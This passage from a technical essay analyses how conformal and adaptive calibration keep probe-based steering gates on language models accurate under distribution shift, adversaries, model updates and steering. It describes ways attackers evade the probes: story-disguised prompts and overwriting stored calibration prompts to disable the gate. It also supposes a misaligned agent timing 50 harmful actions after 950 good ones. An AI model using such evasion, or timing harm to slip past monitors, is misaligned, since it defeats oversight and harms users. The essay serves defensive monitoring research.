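where α is the target, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the gate wrongly opened and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and their step size of 0.005, each false intervention lowers the working budget by 0.00475 and each correct abstention raises it by 0.00025. These changes cancel when the gate opens on one safe input in twenty. After the school arrives, false interventions become more common, so the working budget falls and the threshold rises until the balance returns.

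The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary chose. After T safe inputs, the average false intervention rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

Starting from α₁ = 0.05, this bound is about 191/T, so the operator needs about 19,100 labelled safe inputs to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point in the worst case. In a simplified calculation by Gibbs and Candès, the gap depends on how far the starting budget is from the right one, and about 1,000 inputs would be enough here.

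A larger step speeds this up but makes the gate unstable. With γ = 0.05, the worst case falls to 2,000 inputs, but two false interventions in a row would push the working budget below zero. The gate would then stay shut for every input until the budget recovered. At the smaller step size, this takes eleven false interventions in a row. Users who knew how to trigger them could keep the gate shut for everyone.

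The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. A gate that opened on every safe request one day in twenty, and on none the other days, would meet a 5% target. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, which the original paper gave only under stronger assumptions. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds up the adaptation, but its coverage guarantee is still for the long run.

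Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility. Its coverage stayed close to the 90% target through periods such as the 2008 crisis, when a fixed method's coverage for Fannie Mae fell well below it. A forecaster can check a volatility prediction the next day, but the operator of a gate may never learn whether the gate was right, because steering replaces the output that would have shown this.

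### Attackers who respond to the gate

None of these repairs works well against someone who adapts to the gate. An attacker who can see when the gate opens will discard the prompts that trigger it and keep the ones that pass. New attacks therefore tend to score lower than the calibration examples and are not exchangeable with them. If a gate misses 5% of harmful prompts and the attacker tries 50 variations, at least one gets through 92% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

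Reweighting doesn't help, because the distribution of the attacker's inputs changes whenever the operator moves the threshold. Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run guarantee only if the operator finds out about every successful attack. Even then, the attacker can choose which harms get through as permitted misses.

Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to hide each of their cyberattack requests inside a story, and checked that the model's replies to the rewritten prompts were still harmful. With its threshold unchanged, their selected probe missed 8.58% of plain short attacks but 42.46% of the disguised ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed the same share of plain attacks but only 20.65% of the disguised ones. Each rewrite took a single attempt, and a more elaborate procedure that used feedback from failed attempts was not significantly better, so an attacker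 did not need to be persistent to exploit the probe's weakness.

### Probes on new kinds of input

Probes can also fail on new kinds of input when nobody is trying to evade them. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. It flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so an operator who checked only false alarms would not have noticed the problem. Training on long prompts cut its miss rate on the long-prompt attacks to 1.34%, at 22 times the training cost. The selected probe also missed 26.25% of conversations that became malicious over several turns.

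After a shift, the activations often still contain the information a probe needs, but in a different direction. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. On long answers, the probes were worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones when their training data left out the test domain, and they mostly failed when they had been trained on a different task. Probes trained on each dataset separately still worked well. A new threshold cannot fix a probe that has failed in this way, because its scores no longer rank the inputs properly.

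Some probes do generalise. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a frozen probe for errors in which a model mixes up which facts in its prompt belong together. On all six models, the probe still outperformed the model's own confidence, by an average of 0.100, when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interference changed. When two of these changed at once, it kept its advantage on five of the six. The task itself stayed the same under these shifts, which may explain why this probe generalised better.

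### When the developer updates the model

A gate's calibration can also drift while users' requests stay the same. If the developer updates the model, the same prompt produces different activations, and the probe gives it a different score. Likelihood-ratio weights can't correct this, because the mix of prompts hasn't changed.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged after various updates to the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with drops this large in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box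 Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast on Qwen2.5-3B, where standard probes lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC after fine-tuning for refusals but showed no comparable loss after quantisation.

Smaller technical changes do little harm. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the numerical precision or the number of prompts processed together flipped fewer than one in a thousand of the probe verdicts on prompts. During generation, the same changes can alter the words the model writes, and the verdict then changes with the text.

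AUROC can stay almost constant while the gate's error rates change greatly. If an update adds the same amount to every score, their ranking stays the same, but many more inputs cross the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this using probes that detect harmful prompts, with thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts. The table shows five of the updates they tested. The first column is the ratio of the new false positive rate to the old one, averaged over repeated splits of the data.

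| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

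In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the last row it fell, but the probe also lost half of its detections. A developer who tracked only AUROC would have noticed neither problem. Updates to models that already followed instructions mostly had smaller effects, and six of the nine changed the false positive rate by less than a factor of two. The two groups of tests also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

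These results also qualify the finding in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) that probes trained on base models carry over to their successors. That finding is based on how well the probes rank prompts. Shire and Kim point out that, at their default threshold, the probes produce more false alarms on some successors when benign prompts sound harmful.

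When only the model has changed, the operator only needs to run the stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold from their new scores, without any new labels. In nine tests, this brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold can't restore the probe's lost ability to rank harmful prompts above benign ones. After the first Mistral update, the probe with its reset threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

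Duan proposed a different repair, a map that converts the new model's activations back into the old model's. Judged by AUROC, it repaired all 111 damaged probes it was tried on. Shire and Kim tried two versions of such a map and found that they preserved the ranking, but that the false positive rate at the old threshold was often still too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5. With one version, this happened in every test. A developer who uses such a map should therefore set the threshold again.

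Whoever can write to the stored prompts can disable the gate. With 1,000 stored prompts, a 1% limit allows ten to score above the threshold. If an attacker replaces ten with harmful prompts that have very high scores, they use up the allowance, and the new threshold ends up above every benign prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the gate then flagged between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### When steering changes what the gate reads

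Steering can make deployment data differ from the calibration data. A gate that checks every token processes activations that earlier steering has already altered and text that the unmodified model might never have written, neither of which appears in a calibration set of ordinary replies. CAST avoids this problem by checking the prompt once, before steering begins.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. There are countably many possible prompts, so the activations they produce form a countable set of points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points lands on another with probability zero. The proof covers random vectors and vectors computed in the usual way, as the difference between two groups' average activations, for models with smooth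 internal functions and ordinary random starting weights. An adversary can design a vector that produces a reachable activation at one token, but the activations then almost surely diverge at the next.

For a gate, the theorem means that the steered and unsteered activations have a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible value. Likelihood-ratio weights therefore don't exist, and a bound based on the activations gives no guarantee. The gate may still work, since probes also work on new prompts, whose activations match nothing in the calibration set. Whether it does depends on how far steering moves the score. The operator can measure that by calibrating on complete runs with steering on, and should repeat the calibration after changing the steering vector or its strength.

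Mishra and colleagues conclude that a successful steering attack doesn't show that a user could achieve the same result with a prompt. The reverse caution applies to gates, because a probe that withstands every prompt in a test may still give a wrong reading on a steered activation.

### Limiting how far a new policy can move

An intervention also changes the data an operator later collects. Users who get a refusal rephrase their requests, and an agent that the gate stops never reaches the states that would have followed. If the operator then recalibrates on the new data, the new threshold depends on the previous one. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this feedback covariate shift when past data determine the distribution of new inputs.

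Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, handle the part of the shift that the system itself causes. A policy gives each possible action a probability in a given context, and a language model is a policy whose actions are replies. The method starts from a safe policy with a known acceptable risk and a new policy that nobody has tested. It combines them as

π_β(a) ∝ min(π_new(a), β·π_safe(a))

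Suppose the safe policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the new policy gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With β = 2, the cap reduces the third value from 0.8 to 0.2. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the system takes the unfamiliar third action 50% of the time instead of 80%. A larger β lets the system move further from the safe policy toward the new one.

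To choose β, the method reweights the losses recorded under the safe policy to estimate the risk at each setting. Here the operator knows both policies, so the weights can be computed from their probabilities without a classifier. The method starts with the smallest β and increases it until the estimated risk, including a worst-case allowance for the next action, would exceed the limit. The expected loss then stays within the limit plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one calibration example were different.

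In a test on designing sequences, more than 80% of the unrestrained new policy's proposals eventually broke the design rules, while the method kept violations under control. None of the experiments involved steering. An operator worried about false interventions could treat the unsteered model as the safe policy and the steered model as the new one, but long replies would produce very large weights. If steering makes each of 500 tokens just 2% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 20,000 times more likely. Weights that large leave almost no effective sample, so the method would probably keep the system close to the unsteered model.

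Prinster and colleagues also assume that the mix of contexts stays the same. Their method would correct for the effect of a new steering vector on the replies, but not for the arrival of the school.

### Control without assumptions about the data

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop that assumption too. In their system, an agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U(a). A group of weaker overseers, such as smaller models, scores each action and also a cautious baseline a₀, such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's:

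Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), so a larger λ makes it more cautious. After each action it observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

This applies the idea behind adaptive conformal inference to actions. It comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) and requires only that the system be "eventually safe", meaning that once λ exceeds some level λ_safe, losses are low, if necessary after a short delay. Overman and Bayati prove that their system always chooses the baseline when λ is large enough, so it meets this condition if the baseline is safe.

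The bound follows from adding up the updates. Over T actions, λ changes by η times the total loss in excess of αT. If losses stop as soon as λ passes λ_safe, λ can't rise more than one step above that level. The average loss is therefore at most

α + (λ_safe − λ₀ + η) / (ηT)

With λ_safe = 10, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the excess is at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 actions and 1 point after 10,000. This bound doesn't depend on any assumption about the inputs, so it would still hold after the school's arrival.

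Overman and Bayati tested the system on coding tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent stronger than its overseers, and on text games that record ethical violations. Violation rates closely matched the targets in both settings.

The method has to observe the loss after every action, but a hidden flaw in code may not show up for months. It also limits only the average failure rate to α, so the failures can come at any time, even all together. With α = 5%, a misaligned agent could behave well for 950 actions and then take 50 harmful ones. This might be tolerable when the failures are spoiled mathematics answers, but not when a single failure could delete a database.

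For a steering gate, the safe baseline depends on which error counts as the loss, as does the default when calibration fails. If the loss includes both errors, never steering and always refusing are both unsafe, and the condition can fail.

### The reply that steering replaces

Both feedback methods require knowing whether each decision was a mistake, but when the gate opens, the model never generates the unsteered reply needed to judge that. A refusal to answer a question about malware looks the same whether the model would otherwise have written sound defensive advice or a working virus.

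User complaints don't fill this gap. A teacher whose pupils can't get help with algebra may well complain, but an attacker who gets a harmful answer won't, and many people who are refused unnecessarily will just go elsewhere.

The operator can recover the missing reply by auditing a random sample:

1. Draw requests at random from all traffic, regardless of whether the gate opened.
2. Generate a reply to each one with steering and another without it, and keep the extra replies away from the user.
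3. Have people, or a judge checked against people, assess both replies without knowing which is which.
4. Count a false intervention wherever the gate opened and the unsteered reply was acceptable.

To measure just the false intervention rate, the operator needs the second reply only for requests that opened the gate. Generating both replies for every request also shows how often steering makes a reply better or worse. Borderline cases may need several replies of each kind.

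An operator needs only a modest number of audits to detect a rise in false interventions. Suppose the operator audits 170 safe requests and raises an alarm if the gate wrongly opened on 14 or more. Under the binomial distribution, the alarm goes off 4.7% of the time if the gate's true rate of false interventions is 5%, and 81% of the time if the rate has risen to 10%. At the school's rate of 16%, it would go off more than 99% of the time. An audit of 40 requests, with an alarm at five or more false interventions, is enough to catch a rise to 16% about four times in five.

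An operator who repeats this test every week will eventually get a false alarm. The betting method from the section on repeated checks limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The operator starts with a stake of 1, doubles it after each false intervention, multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 after each correct abstention, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the false intervention rate is 10% from the start, reaching 20 takes about 145 audits on average, and at 16% it takes about 46. The stake shrinks during a long quiet period, which would delay the alarm, so the operator should reset it to 1 from time to time, accepting a new 5% risk at each reset.

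Random audits are much worse at finding missed interventions. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 170 will probably contain no harmful ones. The operator can audit high-scoring requests more often and then weight each result by the inverse of its probability of selection. These weights are exact because the operator set the selection probabilities, but the audits will still rarely include a harmful request with a very low score.

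The accuracy of audits of agents and long conversations also depends on how well a simulation matches the real setting. The first steered reply may change what the user says or the agent does next, so the audit has to continue the unsteered run in a simulation.

In the school's case, 170 audited requests would include about 34 mathematics problems, and the gate would have wrongly opened on about 20 of them, so the operator could see both the rise in wrong openings and its cause. The sample can also serve as a small new calibration set, because it comes from current traffic. To meet a 5% budget on average, the new threshold may let at most seven of the 170 requests open the gate.
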